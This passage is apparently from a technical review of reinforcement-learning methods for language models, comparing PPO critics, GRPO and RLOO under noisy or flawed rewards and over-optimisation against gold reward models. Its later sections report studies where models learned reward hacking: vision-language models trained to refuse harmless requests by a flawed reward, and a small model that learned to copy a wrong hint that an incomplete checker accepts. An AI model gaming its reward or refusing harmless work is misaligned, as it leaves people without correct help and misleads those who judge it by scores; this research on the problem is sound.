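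*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains on MATH500 from training Qwen's mathematics models with random rewards, but not for several other model families. Chen and colleagues summarise a proposed explanation that attributes the gains to clipping's upper limit on the probability ratio. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Because likely tokens can gain much more probability, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Accuracy improves if those tendencies lead to correct answers, perhaps because the model saw the test problems before.

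Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in December 2025 by turning clipping off. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin flip, 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty, and repeated the runs several times. Without clipping, accuracy on MATH500 often improved even though entropy rose, so the gains don't require clipping or a fall in entropy. With clipping, entropy fell, as Park and colleagues also found, and accuracy sometimes fell too.

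They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping removes. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because, with random rewards, the unclipped part points in a different direction each time and averages out. A much smaller effect that always points the same way can matter more over a long run, and their own entropy measurements show that clipping has such an effect.

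Chen and colleagues also found gains outside Qwen's mathematics models, including in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and weaker model, didn't improve in the same way. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. They conclude that random rewards help models that already solve most of their training problems.

Their explanation for this pattern is incomplete. They calculate how much of the total advantage that correct answers should receive is lost when the rewards are random. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct, the proper total, before any division by the group's spread, is

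$$n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right)$$

and the average loss is exactly the same. With 12 correct answers out of 16, both are 3. Correct answers are therefore left with an average advantage of zero, however strong the model is. That may help explain why random rewards do little damage to a strong model, but not why they improve it.

Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who attribute the reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and the evaluation, and who found that random rewards sometimes made models worse. Clipping plausibly contributed to the gains in some of the original runs, but the gains without clipping must have another cause, which nobody has yet identified.

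## What a learned value baseline can and cannot filter out

PPO and GRPO both clip, and they differ mainly in that PPO has a critic and GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group. Because the critic learns from thousands of responses, its predictions can average out some of the noise in individual scores. Subtracting these predictions as a baseline makes updates less noisy, but it doesn't change which responses training favours on average.

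### Why a baseline can't correct the reward

Take a prompt $x$ and a baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on which response the policy samples. The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

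The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. If the reward model's score is $\tilde r = r + e$, the expected gradient is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde r - b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[r] + \nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[e]$$

The baseline has cancelled, but the error's term remains. For a systematic error that term isn't zero, and no choice of $b$ changes it.

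The result also holds for each token if the baseline depends only on what comes before that token (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, *Learning Without Critics?*, 2025). PPO's critic meets this condition when it predicts the reward from the earlier tokens alone. The mean score of a group of $G$ responses doesn't quite meet it, because it includes the response's own score. This multiplies Dr. GRPO's expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ but doesn't change its direction.

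A baseline can reduce variance. According to *BASIS* (2026), the best baseline under suitable conditions is the value function, which is the average reward the policy would earn from a given point on. A critic tries to learn this function. GRPO estimates it from the group, and the simplest form of REINFORCE++ uses one average for the whole batch, which may be far from the value for a particular prompt.

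Even a perfect critic would remove little of the reward model's random error, because a response's own error stays in its advantage whatever the baseline. If the errors are independent with standard deviation $s$, the noise in the advantage is $s$ with a perfect critic and $s\sqrt{G/(G-1)}$ under RLOO, whose baseline includes the average error of the other $G-1$ responses in the group. The noise is therefore 15% larger under RLOO than with a perfect critic in a group of four, and 7% larger in a group of eight.

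### A list that scores too high

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a paragraph and a bulleted list, each with a true reward of 2. The reward model overrates lists by 1, so it scores the paragraph 2 and the list 3. The policy gives each answer half the time. PPO trains its critic to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the scores, so the critic learns the average score, 2.5. The mean score of a group with four of each answer is also 2.5.

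| Baseline | Value | List's advantage | Paragraph's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| True reward | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| Critic | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Group mean | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The answers are equally good, so they should have the same advantage. But the list's advantage is 1 higher with every baseline, even when the baseline is the true reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would widen the advantages to ±0.94.

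The critic keeps learning as the policy changes. Once the policy gives the list 90% of the time, the average score is 2.9, so the list's advantage is +0.1 and the paragraph's is −0.9. The gap is still 1, and without a KL penalty the policy eventually almost never gives the paragraph.

An accurate critic may even help PPO learn this mistake faster. When the policy writes a bullet as its first token, the critic's prediction rises from 2.5 to 3, because lists have always scored 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the bullet gets an advantage of +0.5 and every later token gets zero. Under Dr. GRPO, all the tokens in the list get +0.5. PPO's update is therefore less noisy and concentrates on the token that leads to the undeserved reward.

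### Where a critic improves on a group's mean

A critic keeps one bad score from shifting the baseline for the rest of a small group, which is how the overrated summary D lowered B's advantage under Dr. GRPO. If a critic had learned from many similar prompts to predict 2.0, B's advantage would be +0.2 instead of −0.55. But D's advantage would be +0.8 instead of +0.05, because D's score would no longer raise the baseline.

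PPO also needs only one response per prompt, so a batch of the same size can cover more prompts. Like RLOO and Dr. GRPO, it avoids dividing by the standard deviation of a small group's rewards.

These benefits depend on an accurate critic. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, measure accuracy by explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r)}$$

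Explained variance is 1 if the critic predicts every reward exactly and 0 if its predictions are no better than a constant. Pan and colleagues show that it is positive only if the critic's errors vary less than the true values. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for the true values and 0.4 for the critic's errors, a plain average is the better baseline.

During PPO training on the puzzle Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, while gradients were large and the success rate was low and unstable. In a separate test on the game FrozenLake, random noise was added to the predictions of a fully trained critic. The policy got worse as the noise increased and collapsed at the highest level, so inaccurate predictions alone can make training fail.

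Their own method, EVPO, uses the critic when explained variance is positive and the average reward otherwise. The best success rates were:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

PPO clearly beat GRPO on the three multi-step tasks, but not in mathematics. The size of its lead may depend on the set-up, since GRPO did far better on FrozenLake in *RAGEN-2*. All four tasks have automatic rewards, so the results show how critics perform with random and varied outcomes, but don't test them with a faulty reward model.

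### When the critic's predictions replace the reward

PPO usually computes its advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the weighted sum of the critic's step-by-step surprises in which $\lambda$ sets the weights. Write $V_t$ for the critic's prediction just before token $t$. If the only reward is the score $\tilde r$ after the last token $T$, the sum can be rearranged into

$$A_t = \lambda^{T-t}\,\tilde r + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\,V_{t+k} \;-\; V_t$$

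The weights on the score and on the later predictions add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the later predictions drop out, leaving $\tilde r - V_t$. At $\lambda = 0$ every token except the last gets $V_{t+1} - V_t$, which doesn't contain the score. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the score has a weight of 60% for a token ten places before the end and 0.6% for a token 100 places before it.

A critic can filter noise when $\lambda < 1$. Suppose the reward model scores one response 1 point too high, for a reason the critic can't predict. At $\lambda = 1$, every token's advantage is 1 too high. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the error is still 1 at the last token, but it is 0.60 ten tokens earlier and 0.006 a hundred tokens earlier. Summed over a 200-token response, the error is 200 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 20 at $\lambda = 0.95$.

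But GAE filters out only what the critic fails to predict. Bullets and length are easy to recognise, so a well-trained critic includes them in its predictions. In the list example, the prediction rises from 2.5 to 3 after the first bullet, so the bullet gets the full +0.5 even at $\lambda = 0$.

Replacing the score also adds the critic's own errors to the gradient. The prediction $V_{t+1}$ depends on token $t$, so the proof that baselines add no bias doesn't cover it. Suppose the reward model correctly scores a list and a paragraph at 2 each, but the critic predicts 2.5 at the start, 3 after a bullet and 2 after the first word of the paragraph. At $\lambda = 1$ the bullet and the word both get −0.5, so the update favors neither. At $\lambda = 0$ the bullet gets +0.5 and the word gets −0.5, so the policy learns to write lists even though the reward model scores them no higher.

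Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, work out when this bias is worth accepting. They compare the direction of an estimated gradient with the exact gradient of the training reward, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. For a batch of $B$ responses it is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the similarity after averaging over unlimited data and $\nu$ measures the noise. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while a method without a critic has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 responses, PPO's similarity is 0.57 and the other method's is 0.30. With 10,000 responses, the figures are 0.80 and 0.95. Larger batches average out noise but not the critic's bias, so PPO never gets above 0.8. Nor does either method escape the reward model's systematic errors, because the gradient that both aim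 for already contains them.

### VRPO: a modified critic under noisy rewards

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (*VRPO*, 2025; presented at ACL, July 2026) tested whether a critic can be made to filter faulty rewards by changing PPO's critic in two ways. First, an information bottleneck compresses the critic's representation of a response, penalising detail that doesn't help to predict the reward. Second, the critic must also predict the text itself through a language model's fixed output layer, with extra training on the tokens where it is most uncertain. This second change is meant to keep the critic focused on meaning.

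In the main test, Qwen3-8B learned to handle customer-service conversations using a reward model trained on 36,000 labelled examples. GPT-4o simulated the other party and graded the results against fixed criteria. Each score below is the average of three completion rates.

| Training steps | GRPO | Ordinary PPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.87% | 85.87% | 85.87% |
| 50 | 83.63% | 88.17% | 88.13% |
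| 100 | 48.10% | 81.40% | 88.07% |
| 150 | 39.10% | 52.40% | 85.33% |
| End | 36.17% | 40.13% | 83.80% |

An ordinary critic delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. At step 100, PPO was 33 points ahead of GRPO, but by the end both had lost more than half their original score. VRPO finished about two points below its starting score. Its best result was no better than ordinary PPO's at step 50, so stopping PPO at that point would have worked as well, provided the right stopping point was known.

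Although Zhu and colleagues call the reward errors noise, they trace most of the collapse to length. Responses grew sharply under PPO and GRPO, while VRPO's stayed at about 95 tokens. A reward that favors length has a systematic error, which makes VRPO's success hard to explain. A bottleneck should keep information about length, since length predicts the reward well. And if $\lambda$ were 1, no critic could change the expected gradient. VRPO's critic may have limited the effect of length through the predictions that replace the score at lower values of $\lambda$, or the policy may simply have moved more slowly. Comparing the methods at equal distances from the reference model would help distinguish these explanations.

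The same paper also reports tests on mathematics and science questions with unreliable labels. A model answered each training question five times, and its most common answer became the label, whether or not it was right. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Ordinary PPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.37% | 14.41% | 23.65% | 20.60% | 25.08% |
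| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.78% | 32.43% | 32.19% | 32.51% | 34.56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.64% | 35.19% | 36.59% | 34.55% | 38.14% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, PPO beat GRPO by six points, and Dr. GRPO, which has no critic, beat PPO by three. GRPO's poor result is therefore more likely due to its division by the group's spread than to its lack of a critic. Ordinary PPO also left two of the three models slightly worse than before training.

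VRPO had the highest average for all three models, although some of its leads depend on very few questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, its whole lead over Dr. GRPO comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where it solved about three more. In a related test on four mathematics benchmarks, neither change to the critic helped by itself. Ordinary PPO averaged 39.5%, compared with 38.5% with only the bottleneck, 39.3% with only the language training and 42.4% for VRPO. The results favour VRPO's particular modified critic and count against the idea that PPO's usual critic filters out reward errors.

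### VIMPO: values without a critic

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, give each token its own advantage without training a critic. They start from the best policy under a KL penalty. For that policy, the ratio between its probability for a token and the reference model's probability reveals how much the token raises the expected reward. VIMPO trains the policy so that these ratios, added up over a response, match the response's reward minus the group's mean:

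$$\mathcal{L}_V = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_t \beta\left(\log u_t - \mathrm{KL}_t\right) - \big(r - \bar r\big)\right]^2$$

Here $u_t$ is the policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the reference model's, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the two models' distributions over that token. The bracketed term in the sum is also the token's advantage in a clipped update like PPO's.

For the noise test, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and flipped each right-or-wrong reward with 25% probability. This halves the expected reward gap between right and wrong answers, according to the flip-rate formula. After 200 steps, VIMPO averaged 35.9% on four benchmarks and GRPO averaged 32.2%. With correct rewards and full-length training, VIMPO averaged 39.5% and GRPO averaged 37.4%.

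VIMPO's lead was larger with noise (3.7 points) than without it (2.1), but this doesn't show that it tolerates noise better. It also learned faster than GRPO with correct rewards, so it might have had a similar lead after 200 steps without noise. Each result comes from one run. VIMPO has no critic, takes its baseline from the group and wasn't compared with PPO, so its results aren't evidence for PPO's critic. If anything, they suggest that token-level advantages can help without a critic.

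### How critics destabilise training

PPO can fail badly even when the rewards are exact. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, where the model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced this to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. Used as a critic, it predicts more and more reward as the response goes on, so nearly every token looks like an improvement. These false gains add up over the remaining tokens, so they are largest for tokens near the beginning. The policy then favours early tokens, and its responses get shorter. The answer-checker does not reward short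 responses, so the critic alone caused the bias.

A low $\lambda$ causes another problem, because PPO also uses it to compute the critic's training targets. At 0.95, the final reward barely affects the targets for early tokens, so the critic learns their values mostly from its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained the critic with $\lambda = 1$, starting before the policy's first update, and kept 0.95 or a similar value for the policy. With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME was 5.6% for ordinary PPO, 35.8% for GRPO and 41.9% for PPO with these changes.

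They also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while the critic's stayed at 1:

| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

Relying partly on the critic's predictions helped a lot when the critic was good. The prediction that PPO subtracts leaves the policy gradient unbiased whatever the value function, but the later predictions that replace the reward can bias it. Yuan and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that any value function leaves the gradient unbiased, and their own collapsed run is a good counterexample.

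Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found that critics can also cause trouble at $\lambda = 1$, where their errors no longer bias the policy. The trouble starts with how noisy rewards affect the critic's training. For the critic's final layer, whose input is the feature vector $h$, the expected squared size of the gradient is

$$\lVert h\rVert^2\Big[\big(V-\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\tilde r)\Big]$$

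Random noise leaves the best prediction at the mean reward, so the critic averages it out in the long run. But the noise makes individual updates larger. Suppose the critic's prediction is off by 0.1 on two prompts, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 on one and 0.5 on the other. The expected squared error is 0.0125 for the first prompt and 0.26 for the second, about 21 times as much. Prompts with noisy rewards can therefore dominate the critic's training. A reward model's random errors add to the variance of the rewards, which makes the critic harder to train.

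EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. Unlike GRPO's division of the advantages, this only changes each prompt's weight in the critic's training, and the best prediction is still the mean reward. EasyPPO also splits each batch into four smaller critic updates, so that an extreme gradient affects fewer responses.

EasyPPO's remaining change is to exclude responses cut off by the length limit from the policy's training but not the critic's. Developers often exclude such responses because their rewards are unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues excluded them for both the policy and the critic, the share of unfinished responses rose towards 100%. The critic had learned the average reward of finished responses only, so the policy had no incentive to finish.

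| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, unfinished responses left out for the policy | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

These are the best validation scores from one run each, and the gains are modest. The methods differed more in stability. In three programming runs per method, PPO with the same rule for unfinished responses collapsed twice, while EasyPPO never collapsed.

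### Training with and without a critic

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues questioned whether RLHF needs a critic to reduce variance. They trained Llama-7B on chat with PPO at $\lambda$ values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. As with clipping, their explanation is that the strong starting model already has fairly steady gradients, so the critic's bias isn't worth accepting. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite at $\lambda = 1$, which may be because their responses were much longer and their critic was better trained.

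Ahmadian and colleagues also compared whole methods, with GPT-4 judging how often each one's responses beat reference answers:

| Method | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Three other responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE | Running average of all rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping | Critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
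| PPO | Critic | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

In the two middle rows, which are the most informative, a single running average shared across all prompts did at least as well as a learned critic. PPO's very low result in the last column probably has a more specific cause. Its responses there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which looks like the same shrinking that Yuan and colleagues later described.

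In the same paper, Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the scores and found that RLOO lost less reward than RAFT, which trains only on the best of several responses. They didn't include PPO, so the test doesn't show how a critic handles noise.

Critics have a much better record outside language models. De Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO with several methods without a critic, including a version of GRPO, on five classical control tasks such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk. Over ten runs per setting, PPO did substantially better on every task except pole balancing, which is short and simple. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GRPO because its groups mixed episodes from different starting positions, which made the group's mean less useful for judging how well each episode had gone. PPO also discounted later rewards slightly, while the other methods did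 not.

They suggest that language models can do without a critic because the policy already works well before reinforcement learning begins and the reward comes only once, at a clear end. In control tasks, a critic can distinguish good moments from bad ones within an episode, whereas GRPO gives every action in the episode the same advantage.

Wei and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which all the episodes in a GRPO group started from the same position or prompt. They varied the batch size, the task length and how much PPO relied on its critic across more than 1,200 runs. When a simulated robot took only 5 actions per episode, Dr. GRPO outperformed PPO with batches of 16 or more. With 200 actions, PPO still performed better at a batch size of 65,536, unless it relied very heavily on its critic.

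For language models, the critic helped mainly when batches were small. In mathematics, PPO stopped leading at 256 responses per batch when it relied lightly on its critic. When it relied heavily on the critic, GRPO overtook it at 1,024. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led until batches reached 2,048 responses, though each setting was trained only once. Wei and colleagues' critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer in mathematics, which a chat critic would lack. Where the two methods perform equally well, GRPO is the better choice because it takes less compute.

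## Experiments on whether PPO over-optimises less

PPO combines clipping with a critic, so it might resist a faulty reward model better than either part would alone. If so, its true reward should stay high in long runs, and should fall later or less steeply than GRPO's when both methods train on the same scores. Experiments since 2022 give fairly clear evidence on the first prediction. The second is much harder to settle, because PPO and GRPO differ in more than their resistance to reward-model errors.

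### PPO against a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the setup that these experiments follow. A gold reward model labels pairs of responses, and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learn from those labels. PPO then trains a policy against one of the proxies. Scoring a response with the gold model takes little compute, so the researchers can track the true reward throughout training.

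They measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point by the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$. The gain in gold reward closely fits

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.2, for example, the formula gives:

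| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.02 |

The proxy reward would keep rising throughout. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies over-optimise less, which corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.15 in this example moves the peak to a distance of 20 and doubles its height to 3.0, so a somewhat better reward model can allow much more training.

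Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. At a given KL distance from the initial policy, a penalty raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty also made the policy stop moving sooner, so it worked much like ending training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their other settings.

Their proxies learned from the gold model's labels with no errors added. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model. When PPO trained against a single 44-million-parameter proxy, it over-optimised unless the KL penalty coefficient was as high as 0.2. A penalty that strong prevented the gold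 reward from falling, but also kept it clearly below what the policy could have reached.

### What kept PPO's gold reward from falling

Coste and colleagues got better results by changing the reward. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores cautiously. One rule takes the lowest of the five scores. The other takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance:

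$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(x,y) - \lambda_u\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(R_i(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose the five reward models score a response 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.8, and the last score is a mistake. The mean is 2.6, so averaging still gives the policy some extra reward for the mistake. Taking the lowest score gives 1.9, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 1.99, so both conservative methods remove nearly all of that extra reward.

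Without a KL penalty, these rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single proxy needed, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. The final gold reward matched or beat the single-proxy average at every penalty strength. The large improvements the paper highlights, about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, come from best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of many responses without training the policy.

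Ensembles don't always work this well. Ono and colleagues got a very poor result with three reward models. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that PPO often over-optimised against an ensemble of four. They argue that all four models may overrate a response that is unlike anything in the training data.

Their ordinary PPO runs directly test clipping and a critic, since they used both, with the usual clipping range of 0.2 and no KL penalty. The policy had 7 billion parameters, the gold model had 8 billion, and the proxies ranged from 774 million to 2.7 billion. PPO over-optimised, and its responses grew almost to the maximum length.

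Dai and colleagues trace the problem to unfamiliar text. They gave the proxy a second output that predicts the next token in its own training data, and call a token "unsupported" if this output assigns it almost no probability. In three PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58% to 62% when they contained unsupported ones. The share of responses with unsupported tokens rose during training.

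The BSPO method keeps PPO's clipping but changes the critic's targets. After an unsupported token, the target is −15, which is lower than any reward the policy could earn; other tokens keep the usual target. This affects the policy only if $\lambda$ is below 1, because at $\lambda = 1$ a token's advantage doesn't depend on the critic's later predictions. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the prediction just after a token has a weight of 0.05 in that token's advantage. If the critic predicts 2 after an ordinary token and −15 after an unsupported one, the unsupported token's advantage is lower by $0.05 \times 17 = 0.85$.

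BSPO's gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and ended higher than any other tested method's. It was still rising at KL distances where PPO with a KL penalty had already begun to over-optimise, so the fall in gold reward depends on where the policy moves as well as how far.

In a second experiment, the reward model learned from the UltraFeedback preference dataset, and GPT-4o compared the trained models. Dai and colleagues converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

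| Method | Start | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,178 | 1,182 | 1,164 |
| PPO with the lowest of several scores | 1,178 | 1,202 | 1,195 |
| BSPO | 1,178 | 1,225 | 1,254 |

By the end, ordinary PPO was slightly worse than the model it started from, and it won 47% of comparisons with its own earlier version. BSPO won 63% of comparisons with PPO. The larger difference is that BSPO kept improving while PPO never gained much.

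BSPO's critic succeeds because it contains information that an ordinary critic lacks, namely which responses the reward model is likely to misjudge.

One can also put information about uncertainty into the reward model and leave PPO alone, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) did in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They used preference data in which several annotators judged each pair, and kept the share of votes for each response instead of only the majority's choice. A Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only by moving the two scores closer together. Their model predicts both a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and the first response wins with probability

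$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the size of either.

Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels per response, recording whether it clears a low and a high quality threshold. If a response clears thresholds of −1 and 1 with probabilities of 84% and 50%, its mean quality must be 1 and its standard deviation 2. The extra labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge.

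A policy with 1 billion parameters was trained by PPO, with a clipping range of 0.2, a critic and a KL coefficient of 0.02, and scored with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The gold reward fell quickly when the reward model was a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, and also when it was a model that predicts a mean and a spread but was trained without threshold labels. When the threshold labels were added, the gold reward stayed high throughout.

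Ordinary tests of the reward models hadn't predicted these failures. On the benchmark RewardBench, the majority-vote model was 75.9% accurate, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the split votes. In best-of-n sampling, those two models and the one without threshold labels performed about equally well.

One source of the threshold labels was a reward model that scores 93.1% on RewardBench. The labels may have helped simply by transferring some of that model's accuracy to the new one, rather than by improving its estimates of uncertainty. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra labels would have been a useful control.

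### Comparing algorithms on one exploitable reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, a GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping limit. They trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used a deliberately flawed reward that gave a response 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for merely containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 otherwise, with deductions for length. A much larger model then judged whether each trained model's response showed reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless request.

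| Method | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48% to 53% across the three sizes |
| RLOO | 67% to 68% across the three sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion parameters, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

GRPO therefore degraded the model less than RLOO did with this reward at every model size, contrary to what one would expect if dividing by the group's spread always amplified errors. Even so, 62% to 75% of GRPO's responses, depending on model size, were worse than those of the model before reinforcement learning. RLOO's responses worsened most often on harmless requests, where 86.1% of the largest model's responses got worse.

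Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards, whereas RLOO passes them on in full. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose one of eight responses is the rewarded sentence, with a score of 5, and the others score −1. The group's standard deviation is 2.12, so GRPO shrinks the gap. If the rewarded sentence scored only 0.06 more than the others, GRPO would enlarge the gap instead:

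| Gap in reward | RLOO advantage of the rewarded sentence | GRPO advantage of the rewarded sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +6.00 | +2.47 |
| 0.06 | +0.06 | +2.47 |

GRPO's advantage is less than half of RLOO's in the first case and about 41 times as large in the second. The experiment covers only errors like those in the first case. A reward model that scores long answers slightly higher resembles the second case, where the ranking of the two methods could well reverse.

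Another possible explanation is that GRPO was at an earlier stage of the same collapse, since it raised the training reward slowest and RLOO raised it fastest. The KL penalty also differed, since RLOO subtracted it from the reward while GRPO kept it as a separate term. With the same coefficient of 0.04, a reward gap of 6 counted less than half as much relative to the penalty in GRPO as it did in RLOO.

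Yao and colleagues propose that DAPO's separate clipping limits preserve variety in larger models but not in small ones. However, they list a single clipping range of 0.2 for DAPO, so the two limits may have been the same. They also report no test that isolates clipping, so the improvement with model size could have another cause.

This comparison did not include PPO. Studies that trained PPO and a group-based method against the same learned reward model, then used an outside judge, have had mixed results. In the customer-service experiment from *VRPO*, PPO collapsed later than GRPO but lost most of its lead by the end. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat PPO in all their RLHF experiments. However, they compared finished models and didn't track the true reward through a long run, so their results are better evidence of quality than of resistance to over-optimisation.

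### When the checker can't see the mistake

GRPO can fail almost completely when a wrong answer earns the same reward as a right one. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) asked Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a sequence of digits according to stated rules. The automatic checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so copying the hint always passed.

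They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the flawed hint and 40% failed the check. Then they ran GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the checker accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct, because training had taught the model to copy the flawed hint.

This is a severe failure, but the researchers had made it easy by showing the model many examples of the trick before reinforcement learning began and supplying the text to copy in every prompt. The experiment shows how GRPO spreads an exploit that is already common, but it provides little evidence about how readily GRPO would discover a rare one.

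Moya and colleagues explain the process with two quantities: the probability $p$ that the checker accepts an answer, and the share $q$ of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is $p(1-q)$, and it falls when

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

Suppose $p$ is 60% and $q$ is 50%, so 30% of all answers are correct. If training raises $p$ to 70% and $q$ to 60%, the average reward rises by a sixth, but the share of correct answers falls to 28%.

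In a small simulation of this process, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell from the beginning.

The analysis follows the exact gradient of the checker's reward and doesn't depend on how GRPO computes advantages. An accurate critic wouldn't help, because a baseline leaves this gradient unchanged. Moya and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If the checker accepts both correct and wrong answers, its rewards are the same whichever of the accepted answers are wrong. A method that uses only the training record therefore can't guarantee to make wrong answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer.

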